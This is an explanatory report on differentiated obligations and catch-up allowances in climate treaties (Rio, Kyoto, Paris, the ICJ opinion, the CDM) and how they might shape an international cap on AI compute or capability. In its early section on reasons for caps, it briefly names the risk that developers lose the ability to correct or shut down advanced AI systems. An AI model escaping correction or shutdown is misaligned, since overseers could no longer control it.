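# Differentiated obligations and catch-up allowances in climate treaties, and their application to AI caps

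## What is an AI cap, and why would some countries get more room under it?

Differentiated obligations are treaty duties that weigh more heavily on some countries than on others. The climate and ozone treaties contain many of them. Industrialised countries took on cuts first, while poorer countries could keep growing for a time under a catch-up allowance. Some researchers and company leaders now want an AI cap, an international limit on how far and how fast advanced AI is developed. Anyone drafting one would face a similar decision about which countries may still grow, because a few countries hold most of the computing power behind advanced AI.

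An AI cap is an agreed upper limit on a measurable input to AI development or a measurable property of the resulting systems.

### What a cap could limit

The first candidate for a cap is the single training run, in which a model learns from data. A run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP, and the cap forbids any run larger than a set number of operations.

A cap could instead limit the stock of specialised AI chips in a country. Analysts add up different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", each equal to the computing power of one H100, a widely used chip designed by the American company Nvidia. Alternatively, a cap could limit models' tested capability. Evaluators would test a model on skills such as hacking, and developers would have to keep its score within an agreed limit.

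The choice matters because most computing power for AI probably does not go to frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power and AI progress. A limit on the largest training runs would therefore leave most of the world's AI chips free for ordinary use, while a limit on chip stocks would restrict ordinary use as well.

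People propose caps for three main reasons. Developers may lose the ability to correct or shut down their systems. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect, stresses this danger in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (September 2026). Criminals or hostile states may misuse a capable model, for instance to break into computer networks. And a country or company that pulls far ahead in AI may gain power over the others faster than they can respond.

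### Three shapes of cap

Suppose that country A now uses 100 units of whatever the cap counts, and country B uses 20. An agreement gives each an entitlement, meaning the amount it may use. Three simple agreements lead to quite different places:

| Shape of cap | A may end at | B may end at | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Uniform ceiling of 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
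| Convergence schedule | 60 | 60 | 120 |

A freeze holds both countries where they are, so A keeps five times as much as B for as long as the agreement lasts.

A uniform ceiling sets the same upper limit for every country. Suppose the limit is 100 units, and country A uses 100 while country B uses 20. A has to stop growing at once, while B has 80 units of headroom (entitlement that it does not yet use) and may grow to five times its current level. The drawback is that total use could rise from 120 to 200.

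A convergence schedule moves unequal entitlements to equal ones by a fixed date. If the two countries allow ten years and take even steps, A falls from 100 units to 60, losing 4 a year, while B rises from 20 to 60, gaining 4 a year. The total stays at 120, but of the three arrangements, only this one requires the leader to give anything up. If the parties also want the total to shrink, they could converge on 40 each, which would still double B's entitlement but cut A's by more than half.

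The form of a cap also depends on what it counts. A limit on training runs is usually the same for every country. If no run may use more than 10 units at a time, both countries can train a model of the largest permitted size, though A can train ten of them at once and B only two. The rule removes A's advantage in the size of its models but not its advantage in chips. A freeze on chip stocks needs a separate number for each country, and somebody has to establish how many chips each country has.

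### How unequal the starting point is

Miailhe puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at around 5, but he names no source. His American and Chinese figures match the shares of AI supercomputer performance that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) reports for March 2025. Epoch AI gave nearly the same shares for May 2025. Miailhe's September 2026 article therefore very probably describes the situation in spring 2025.

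The European number is less well sourced. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter from early 2026, puts the EU at under 5 percent and credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve without further detail, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

The 75 and the 15 also come from an incomplete sample. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the database covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance as of March 2025. Epoch still considered the overall distribution broadly representative, but it has since retired the dataset. The Federal Reserve (2026), whose staff used Epoch's data, advised treating the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little. The older entries are even less reliable. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, China's share rises from about 20 percent at the start of 2019 to about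 40 percent at the start of 2022 and then falls, and Pilz and colleagues could not tell whether the rise was real or came from thin coverage.

In a newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch used customs records and production data to count where chips went, so its estimate did not depend on which clusters were known. The drop from 15 to 10 percent is therefore partly due to the change in method and is not a measured decline.

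Within the new series, though, the American share seems to be growing. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investors' newsletter that summarises Epoch's data, puts the US share of new AI computing power at 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

A third way to count is by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. A separate Epoch AI calculation estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent at that time.

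| What the estimate counts | Date of the data | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| AI compute by destination (Epoch AI) | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| AI compute by owner (Epoch AI) | end of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | just over 5% |

Part of the spread comes from smuggling and renting. The count by owner leaves out smuggled chips, and Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Chinese firms also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) estimates that these make up about a fifth of China's compute supply, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. Most of the overseas capacity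 that ChinaTalk could link to Chinese tenants is in Johor, Malaysia. A chip that a Chinese firm rents there counts as Malaysian by location, as the data-centre company's by ownership and as Chinese by use.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) includes rented chips and so gives a higher estimate, roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, which would give China about a sixth. But that share is uncertain, because the two totals come from different methods and ChinaTalk's analysts are confident in theirs only to within an order of magnitude.

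This uncertainty is awkward for negotiators because a freeze on chip stocks would turn one of these estimates into a legal entitlement, and China would receive two or three times as much under one method of counting as under another. Under every method, though, the United States has much more compute than China, and on Epoch's count by destination it has about seven times as much. On that count, a convergence schedule between these two countries alone would bring each to 41 percent of the present world total. The United States would give up more than two-fifths of its compute, and China's would quadruple.

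Most other countries have very little AI compute. Only 32 countries host data centres specialised for AI, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026), and Africa and Latin America together have 3 percent of the world's AI compute.

### How far the laggards trail

A laggard is a country whose AI capability or compute is well below the world's highest level. China is far behind in compute but much less so in capability. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have reached the same level an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

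Later estimates are similar or a little lower. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, puts the lag at six and a half months. In a study NDTV reported in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. That study looked at cyber tasks, so it is weaker evidence about general capability. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

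China's lag is shorter than the large gap in chips would suggest. Judging by computing power alone, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind, according to 80,000 Hours. Much of the difference seems to come from distillation, in which a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap, and 80,000 Hours likens the effect to a fourfold increase in chips. China therefore stays near the frontier partly through access to the leaders' models, which a cap on chips would not restrict.

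These figures are all for China. Most countries have no competing developer, and Miailhe notes that many "middle powers" lack the computing power to build rival frontier models. Measuring how far behind they are in months is therefore not very useful.

### The objection to a freeze

The laggards' basic objection is that the leaders grew without a limit and want one now that it suits them. A freeze would make a temporary lead permanent. A country seven months behind a moving frontier can expect to reach today's frontier in about seven months, but it will never get there if the agreement freezes tested capability.

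The same holds for chips. Global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that pace, country B would go from 20 units to 100 in about 16 months. Country A would have 500 by then, so B would still have only a fifth of A's compute, but it could do everything A can do today. A freeze would keep B from reaching that level.

Leaders have a fair reply to the half of this complaint that concerns relative position. The rising American share of new chips suggests that the gap would widen without a cap, at least for now, and a freeze would prevent that. A government that cares mostly about its relative position might even prefer the freeze, but one that cares about its absolute level of AI capacity, for the sake of its hospitals, schools and industry, has much more to lose. Its complaint is strongest against a cap on chip stocks, which would limit everyday uses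 of AI, and much weaker against a cap that stops only the largest training runs.

The present distribution already causes resentment, even without a freeze. The Brookings commentary describes the Global South, which has 88 percent of the world's population, as "rule-takers" in AI governance, with less than 10 percent of governance frameworks originating there. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2026) argues that poorer countries face a "double penalty" because they lack both computing resources and the clean energy to run them. Neither work discusses a cap, but both suggest that poorer countries would resent a proposal to lock in present shares.

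Environmental treaties faced the same objection. Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, all states share the duty to protect the environment, but how much each must do depends on its contribution to the harm and its means. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for industrialised countries only. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, placed controls on developing countries too but let them start later. Contraction and convergence, a proposal that governments never turned into a treaty, would cut the world's total emissions while moving all countries to equal emissions per person by a fixed date.

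No AI treaty with such allowances appears to exist. Miailhe treats ozone diplomacy as a model for AI, but the lesson he draws is about sequence. The Vienna Convention of 1985 supplied common definitions and a forum for comparing data, and binding rules followed two years later, once the evidence was available. His argument does not draw on the extra time those rules gave developing countries.

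## What does common but differentiated responsibilities mean, and do its grounds carry over to AI?

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) first appeared as a principle in the Rio Declaration, a non-binding text that governments adopted at a UN conference in June 1992. Under Principle 7, states have differentiated responsibilities "in view of the different contributions to global environmental degradation". Developed countries carry a responsibility of their own under the same principle, because of both the pressure their societies put on the environment and "the technologies and financial resources they command".

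The principle has two grounds: a country should do more if it caused more of the harm (contribution), or if it has the money and technology to do more (capability). In climate policy both grounds mostly apply to the same countries, which makes them easy to confuse, but one can apply without the other. A country that burned coal for a century and then lost its industry has a large contribution and little capability. A country that recently grew rich on banking has the capability to do more, though it caused little of the harm.

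The UN climate convention, which governments negotiated in parallel, is vaguer. Under Article 3, parties should protect the climate in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead. This wording names capability but not contribution. The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept it and added "in the light of different national circumstances".

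### The dispute over past emissions

Contribution could burden developed countries more than any other ground. They account for 57 percent of global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries for 0.4 percent. *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani, 2026) describes how some states kept that record from having consequences in the treaties. The convention's preamble acknowledges that the largest share of emissions came from developed countries, but negotiators deliberately did not connect this fact to responsibility. Neither the Kyoto Protocol, which bound a fixed list of industrialised countries, nor the Paris Agreement refers to historical emissions.

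The phrase "historical responsibility" appeared in a decision of the parties only once, in the preamble to the Cancún Agreements of 2010. The Mexican presidency wrote that text and presented it to the parties in the final hours of the conference as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Rajamani thinks the parties would probably have removed the phrase if they had negotiated the text.

States also disagreed about whether the principle is legally binding. It would create duties if it were part of customary law (the unwritten rules that bind all states) rather than "soft law," which only guides them. During the talks on Article 3, the United States proposed amendments that would have made the principle discretionary and confined it to the convention, so that it could not become customary law.

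Countries also disagreed about who counts as a developing country. Developed countries wanted the principle to reflect present-day economies, and developing countries refused to reopen it. The phrase about national circumstances entered the talks in 2014, soon after a joint statement by the United States and China, and both sides could accept it because each could interpret it in its own way. China and India argued that it changed nothing, since "respective capabilities" already allowed for change over time. The United States argued that it meant the categories themselves could change.

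### What the International Court of Justice decided

The International Court of Justice took a position on several of these disputes in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. The opinion does not bind states, but no court of comparable standing had interpreted the principle in such detail before.

The Court held that states must share the burdens of climate action equitably, taking account of their "historical and current contributions to cumulative GHG emissions" as well as their present capabilities and circumstances. Rajamani considers this a decisive answer to the old dispute over whether historical emissions count. She also concedes that the treaties contain no compelling evidence that the parties ever agreed that they do. Her concession deserves some weight because she was external counsel for Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, in the case.

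The Court relied much less on contribution under customary law. Every state has a duty of care to prevent significant harm to the environment, and the Court tied the level of care to capability. Developed states must meet a more demanding standard, and each state must use "all the means at its disposal". The Court did not discuss whether a large past emitter owes more care than a small one with the same means.

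The Court was clearer about status, holding that whether a state is developed or developing is "not static" and depends on its current circumstances. Developed states lie at one end of a spectrum and the least developed at the other. The states in between include some that have advanced considerably since 1992, and some of these now emit a great deal and are able to address those emissions.

The Court also said that CBDR "does not establish new obligations" but guides the interpretation of treaties and customary environmental law. It called CBDR a manifestation of equity, which is a general principle of law, but did not give CBDR the same legal status.

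Three judges found the opinion too timid:

- Vice-President Sebutinde called CBDR a "cornerstone principle of international law" and argued that it should have led to additional obligations for developed countries.
- Judge Yusuf accused the Court of trying to draw a "formalistic veil" over unequal contributions. In his view the principle should also deal with "present and future inequities".
- Judge Xue held that CBDR is directly applicable as law, and she objected to the middle of the spectrum. By her count it contains 110 developing states, between 40 developed and 44 least developed ones, and without specific criteria it has "no legal basis in the treaties".

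Rajamani replies to Xue that no category in the climate treaties has ever had specific criteria. Governments put themselves on the convention's list of industrialised countries, which at the time roughly matched the membership of the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation. Her answer seems right, and it means that climate law has no tested method of sorting countries for AI negotiators to copy.

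The opinion may change little inside the climate treaties, because under the Paris Agreement each state decides its own contribution and explains why it considers that contribution fair. The review held every five years assesses only collective progress. But Rajamani sees effects in national climate litigation.

### Capability carries over to AI

The Court extended CBDR beyond the climate treaties, but only to other environmental law. An AI treaty would therefore have to adopt the principle anew, and the principle's supporters would have to defend each ground for it on its merits.

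The capability ground carries over to AI easily. A country whose companies can build frontier models also has the engineers, chips and money to test those models, protect them from theft and show inspectors what its developers are doing. Most countries have nothing comparable. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. A cap could therefore place heavier duties on a handful of countries and lighter duties on the rest, and still cover most of the activity it is meant to limit.

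But capability determines only who should carry burdens, such as paying for inspections or reporting test results, not how many chips a country that is behind should be allowed to hold. A government could accept that the United States must do most of the safety work and still insist that every country's chip stock stay at its current size.

Lighter duties also make sense only for countries that do not train frontier models. Suppose a country with a weak safety regulator trains a model as powerful as the leaders' best. If duties depend on a country's capacity to meet them, it should face easier testing rules than the leaders, although strict testing matters most there. This problem is much smaller for emissions, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever releases it and no single factory can cause a catastrophe by itself.

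### Contribution carries over badly

Contribution carries over to AI as a ground only if past AI development had effects that resemble those of cumulative emissions. Past carbon dioxide emissions matter because the gas stays in the atmosphere and still causes warming today, and because they use up a limited global carbon budget. Rajamani ties each state's fair share to how much of that budget the state has already depleted.

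Suppose the budget is 120 units and country A has used 90, leaving only 30 for A and country B together. B can fairly complain that A has taken part of B's share. Suppose instead that AI becomes dangerous when a training run exceeds 10 units. Even if A has already made a hundred runs of 9 units each, that doesn't reduce the number of 9-unit runs B can make.

If every frontier training run carries a small chance of disaster, the risk adds up over future runs. But unlike past emissions, past runs that ended well leave no risk behind, unless the model is still in use or somebody has copied it. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going catastrophically wrong, ten more runs carry a combined risk of about 1 percent, whether the world has already survived five runs or five hundred.

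That exception is the best argument for an AI version of historical responsibility. Trained models and published methods persist, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. By building up this stock, the leaders have brought everyone closer to dangerous capabilities. However, the same stock has helped the laggards, above all China, whose developers stay near the frontier partly by learning from American models. The benefits of burning coal, by contrast, went mostly to the country that burned it. Chinese companies also release some of the strongest open-weight models, so China would share the blame.

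Some groups instead see the past harm in what the AI industry has taken from poorer countries. The Global Digital Justice Forum's submission to the UN, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), bases its case for CBDR partly on "the long term consequences of extractivism in the digital economy", which it says fall disproportionately on the South. *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) describes an AI supply chain that runs from mining to data processing, consumes immense amounts of natural resources and affects workers and communities far from the main beneficiaries. It also points to already documented harms from AI systems themselves, for example in predictive policing.

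Contribution does apply to these harms, because they have happened and somebody caused them. They justify compensation and better rules on mining, labour and data, but they are a poor argument for a catch-up allowance. A larger chip entitlement would go to a government, which might not represent the people harmed, and a right to build data centres would not replace the clean water or fair wages they lost.

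The Court's wording covers "historical and current contributions", and current contribution carries over to AI much better than historical contribution does. People want an AI cap mainly because of future danger, and the countries with the largest training runs today are creating most of that danger. Those countries can owe stricter duties for as long as the runs continue, and no one would have to establish who did what in 2015. AI negotiators could therefore leave aside most of the dispute over history that occupied climate negotiators for three decades.

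A remaining complaint is that leaders grew without limits and would keep their advantage under a freeze. This is a serious fairness concern, but it is about what the leaders gained rather than the damage they caused, so it needs its own argument beyond an appeal to CBDR.

### Need and the right to development

A laggard might appeal to need instead. In 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development, under which all peoples may take part in economic, social, cultural and political development and enjoy its results. Article 22 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights also includes the right. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the right has strong support among developing countries but has been more contested than cultural rights. Climate law also takes some account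 of need. The convention requires "full consideration" of developing countries' specific needs, and the Court listed economic and social development among the circumstances that matter, though it did not treat vulnerability to climate change as a separate basis for differentiation.

Need carries over to AI better than historical responsibility does because it is forward-looking. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) presents AI as "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, is concerned that most of them lack the means to build, govern and benefit from AI.

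The argument from need supports a catch-up allowance mainly under a freeze on chip stocks, because a freeze would limit everyday uses of AI. The argument is weaker under a ceiling on the largest training runs, because a clinic can use a model that somebody else trained.

The South Centre answers this last point by warning that developing countries risk "entrenching dependence on external AI solutions", including systems that foreign companies trained on those countries' own data. The disagreement is about whether access to foreign models is enough for development, or whether a country must be able to build its own. If it must, the claim of need extends to frontier training and conflicts with the safety purpose of the cap. The view that access is enough looks easier to defend, since a right to take part in development does not obviously include a right to produce the most advanced version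 of one particular technology. But a country that relies on foreign models needs some assurance that the supplier will not cut it off.

### Who would be on an AI list?

Negotiators could not simply reuse the climate treaties' lists of countries for AI caps. China counts as a developing country in climate law but is second in the world in AI. The climate convention lists Japan, but not India, as an industrialised country, yet Camelli and de Mooij report at least five AI computing hubs in India and at least four in Japan.

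An AI treaty built on the climate lists would also misclassify some rich countries, giving them a leader's duties with almost nothing to apply them to. Judge Xue counts 40 developed states, but only 32 countries host data centres specialised for AI, and they include China and India. If the two counts are comparable, at least ten developed states have no such data centre.

A new list based on AI indicators would be better, but its results would depend heavily on the indicator. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) takes its count of data centres from an online directory, which lists over 4,438 in the United States, about 500 each in Germany and the United Kingdom, around 369 in China and some 260 in all of Africa. China would rank below Germany on this measure, which is misleading because the count ignores how many AI chips each data centre contains.

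The gap between the United States and China is wider in private AI investment than in compute. Private investment in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to the same authors, a ratio of 23 to one. These figures exclude government spending. The ratio in compute is closer to seven to one, and in capability China trails by only about seven months. A Chinese negotiator seeking a catch-up allowance would therefore cite investment, while an American opposing it would cite test scores.

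"The Global South" would not work as a category either, because a treaty that treated all developing countries alike would give the United Arab Emirates the same catch-up allowance as Fiji. Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, divide the Global South into four types by what countries can do and what they want from AI governance. India, Brazil, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia have enough capacity to pursue their own rules. The Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN balance between outside frameworks, most African Union members put development first, and the small states of the Pacific and the Caribbean rely heavily on templates from international bodies.

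The Court's spectrum describes this situation more accurately than two lists do, but it does not provide numbers. Letting each state classify itself, as the Paris Agreement does, would be worse for a cap, because nearly every government would have a reason to call itself a laggard.

A treaty could avoid this problem by attaching duties to activities. Any country whose developers train a model using more than an agreed number of FLOP would take on the full set of safety duties, whatever its income or its status in other treaties. Graduation, the move from lighter to heavier obligations, would then happen automatically, and China would carry heavy duties because of what its companies do. This works well for testing and inspection but doesn't help with a cap on chip stocks, because each country would still need an entitlement and somebody would have to decide which countries deserve extra.

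### Who has invoked the principle for AI?

Civil-society groups have made the most direct appeals. In its submission of 7 May 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked governments to recognise CBDR as "a ground norm for international AI governance". CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports that the forum describes itself as a coalition of 45 organisations from the Global South. In July the forum repeated the call with the Global South Alliance, a network of 26 organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America.

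The two groups mainly want support. Third World Network reports that they would apply the principle "between developed and developing countries" and ask for global commitments to help the South build "regenerative, locally-led AI infrastructures and models". In their joint statement, which CIPESA (2026) published, they also complain of "neocolonial structures of development" and single out a handful of US and Chinese companies. If those companies' conduct is the basis for differentiated responsibilities, China is among the countries that owe something.

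The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation with close ties to the Chinese government, applies the principle differently in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and the contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. The report objects that "the principle of differentiated responsibility is not reflected in the governance structure", so that developing countries bear heavy compliance burdens with hardly any influence on decisions. It proposes sharing responsibility according to "development level, technological capacity, and governance foundation". An appendix lists CBDR in the climate convention and the World Trade Organization's special treatment of developing countries as relevant experience.

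This is a request for both lighter duties and more support. The most advanced developers would be responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models, while developing countries would get technology transfer, dedicated funds and, in some cases, debt relief. The World Internet Conference also wants to protect "the rights of all countries to equally develop and utilize AI", but it proposes no compute quota. All three of its criteria concern capability rather than contribution, which suits a country in China's position. The proposal is also in some tension with the paper's warning elsewhere that a regulatory gap in any single country could grow into a global risk. The two are consistent only if the lighter duties end once a country begins to train frontier models.

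The Chinese government's own initiatives, at least as state media present them, concentrate on capacity-building. Global Times' *Make AI governance a new ‘intersection’ for global cooperation* highlights a resolution that also calls for support, in this case for capacity-building. China proposed the resolution, and the UN General Assembly adopted it by consensus in July 2024, with more than 140 co-sponsors.

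In the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) of 8 April, Uruguay requested travel funds so that delegates from developing countries could attend the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The request does not show whether the G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, wants CBDR in an AI agreement. The South Centre asked the same Dialogue for a governance framework with benefit sharing. Neither request is for a larger quota, which is unsurprising because no government has proposed a cap with quotas to divide.

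The Dialogue could not have granted one either. As Camelli and de Mooij explain, the General Assembly set it up as a forum for exchanging views and evidence, with no mandate to negotiate. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session in Geneva in July 2026, and according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the co-chairs' summary records the gap in AI capacity between countries as a recurring theme. But even if every delegation endorsed CBDR for AI, governments would still have to write it into a treaty elsewhere.

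## How did the Kyoto Protocol's Annex I split work, and what did it achieve?

The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Before the talks began, governments had agreed in the Berlin Mandate of 1995 to negotiate new commitments for industrialised countries only. China and India became parties in August 2002 without emissions targets.

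### How a target became a number of units

The Kyoto Protocol divided countries by whether they were in Annex I, the 1992 climate convention's list of industrialised countries. Annex I included the rich countries of the time, as well as Russia, Ukraine and other formerly communist countries, known as economies in transition. Annex B of the Protocol capped emissions for nearly all of these countries, each at a percentage of its base-year emissions. Article 3 required the listed countries together to cut emissions to at least 5 percent below 1990 levels.

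The UNFCCC secretariat's page *Kyoto Protocol* lists the individual targets, which differed a good deal. The 15 countries then in the EU had to cut emissions by 8 percent, the United States by 7, and Japan and Canada by 6. Russia, Ukraine and New Zealand only had to return to their base-year level. Norway could emit 1 percent more than in 1990, Australia 8 percent more and Iceland 10 percent more.

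Each country's percentage became a fixed quantity, called its assigned amount. UNFCCC's *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties* (2015) gives the formula as base-year emissions × Annex B percentage × 5, for the five years of the period. Japan's base-year emissions were 1,261.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and its percentage was 94%, so its assigned amount was 1,261.3 × 0.94 × 5, or about 5,928 million tonnes.

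Japan received one tradable unit for each of those tonnes. To comply, a country had to hand in one unit for every tonne it emitted over the five years, and it could buy units from a country with a surplus. Japan emitted 6,392 million tonnes, 7.8 percent more than its assigned amount. By the end of 2013 it had bought about 398 million units and credits abroad, enough to cover most of the gap.

This method is a form of grandfathering, because a country that had emitted more in the past received more units. The choice of base year therefore had a large effect on a country's allocation. Economies in transition could choose a year before their economic collapse, so Poland used 1988 and Hungary used the average of 1985 to 1987. Australia's base rose by almost a third under a rule that let some countries count emissions from clearing forests in their base year. During the commitment period, Australia's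 emissions from all other sources averaged about 30 percent above their 1990 level but were still 8.3 percent below its assigned amount.

### How the EU divided its own target

The EU used a clause in the Protocol that let a group of countries meet a target jointly. The European Commission (2001) proposed that the EU adopt the 8 percent cut as a whole, with a separate emission level for each member state. These levels varied much more than the targets in Annex B. Luxembourg had to cut emissions by 28 percent and Germany by 21, while Spain could increase them by 15 percent, Greece by 25 and Portugal by 27.

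These were catch-up allowances for the poorer members, and the richer ones offset them with deeper cuts. Portugal's emissions averaged about 20 percent above its base year and Greece's about 12 percent, so both stayed within their allowances. Spain's rose by about 24 percent, which exceeded its allowance, but Spain still counted as compliant. Under the joint clause, every member complied as long as the group did, and the 15 countries together emitted 4.1 percent less than their joint amount.

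### Surplus units in Russia and Ukraine

Industrial output in the former Soviet bloc collapsed after 1990, and emissions fell with it. Russia and Ukraine nevertheless received units for 100 percent of their 1990 emissions. The resulting surplus is known as "hot air", since no climate policy had produced it. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine uses 43% of green house gas emission quota in 2008-2012* reports that Ukraine needed less than half of its units. The secretariat's data show how far it stood from other countries:

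| Country or group | Target against base year | Assigned amount, 2008–2012 (million tonnes) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (15 members) | −8% | 19,621 | 18,822 | −4.1% |
| Japan | −6% | 5,928 | 6,392 | +7.8% |
| New Zealand | 0% | 310 | 373 | +20.4% |
| Australia | +8% | 2,958 | 2,711 | −8.3% |
| Russia | 0% | 16,617 | 11,188 | −32.7% |
| Ukraine | 0% | 4,604 | 1,999 | −56.6% |
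| All parties with targets | | 57,642 | 46,723 | −18.9% |

Russia and Ukraine together had about 8 billion units to spare, nearly three-quarters of the surplus for the whole treaty.

The negotiators knew about this in 1997 and, according to *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014), expected the United States to buy large quantities of these units. But the United States stayed out, leaving the units without their main expected buyer. Eastern European countries exported about 800 million units, plus 630 million credits from emission-cutting projects, and earned perhaps a few billion euros. Japan bought some of its units on condition that Ukraine, Estonia and the Czech Republic invest the money in cutting emissions at home.

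Most of the surplus therefore never allowed anyone else to emit more. It mainly made the overall target very easy to meet. According to Morel and Shishlov, the participating countries had a joint target of 4 percent below base-year emissions. If negotiators had deducted the fall in emissions that the economies in transition had already seen by 1997, the same effort would have required a target of 22.5 percent below base-year emissions.

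Governments restricted the surplus at Doha in 2012, when they agreed a second period of targets for 2013 to 2020. Carbon Market Watch (2013), a campaign group, explains that countries outside the second period, including Russia, could not sell their old surplus into it, and that several governments promised not to buy any. A new rule limited the number of units a country could receive at the start of the period, to prevent a new surplus.

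### Buying reductions from countries without targets

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let listed countries pay for emission cuts in unlisted ones. Suppose a power station in India would emit 100,000 tonnes a year, and a foreign investor pays for equipment that reduces this to 60,000. The project earns 40,000 credits, and a country or company that buys them may emit 40,000 tonnes more at home. World emissions stay the same, and the cut happens wherever it is cheapest.

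This works only if the project is additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the credits. If the power station's owners had planned to install the equipment anyway, the buyer of the credits emits 40,000 tonnes more with no matching reduction elsewhere. Nobody can observe what the owners would otherwise have done, and both the buyer and the seller gain from claiming a large reduction. Since India has no cap, its government loses nothing if the claim is exaggerated.

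Joint implementation, a related mechanism for projects inside listed countries, provides some evidence that these incentives matter. The host country had to give up one of its own units for every credit. Morel and Shishlov report that France, which had few units to spare, set strict baselines for projects at its nitric acid plants. Ukraine had a huge surplus and used the most generous baseline it could. An unlisted country hosting a CDM project was in much the same position as Ukraine, though the CDM had stronger international oversight.

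Direct assessments of the CDM have been harsh. In 2016 the Öko-Institut, a German research institute, examined the mechanism for the European Commission and judged that 85 percent of the projects it studied were unlikely to have delivered reductions that were both additional and correctly measured. The institute assessed projects by type and did not audit each one, so the exact share is uncertain.

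By the start of 2014 the CDM had 7,418 registered projects and had issued 1,419 million credits. More than 90 percent of the credits came from China, India, South Korea, Brazil and Mexico, and less than 2 percent from Africa. About 55 percent came from destroying two industrial gases, and the ten largest projects accounted for 45 percent. The money from credits therefore went mostly to a few chemical plants in fast-growing economies, although total investment in CDM projects exceeded $200 billion.

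The mechanism also gave these countries a reason to stay off the list. A country without a target could sell credits for a reduction even if its total emissions rose, while a country with a target had to cover all of its emissions before it could sell any.

### Why the United States and Canada left

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. It opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new limits for Annex I countries unless developing countries also accepted "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period. The resolution had no legal force, but it showed that a treaty failing these conditions was unlikely to get the 67 Senate votes it needed.

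The senators did not demand equal targets. A scheduled limit on the growth of China's emissions might have met their first condition, but the Berlin Mandate had already ruled out such a limit. President Clinton's administration signed the Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

The Protocol could take effect only if the Annex I countries that ratified it accounted for at least 55 percent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, this threshold could not be met unless Russia ratified. Russia ratified in November 2004, arguably in exchange for EU support for its bid to join the World Trade Organization, according to Morel and Shishlov.

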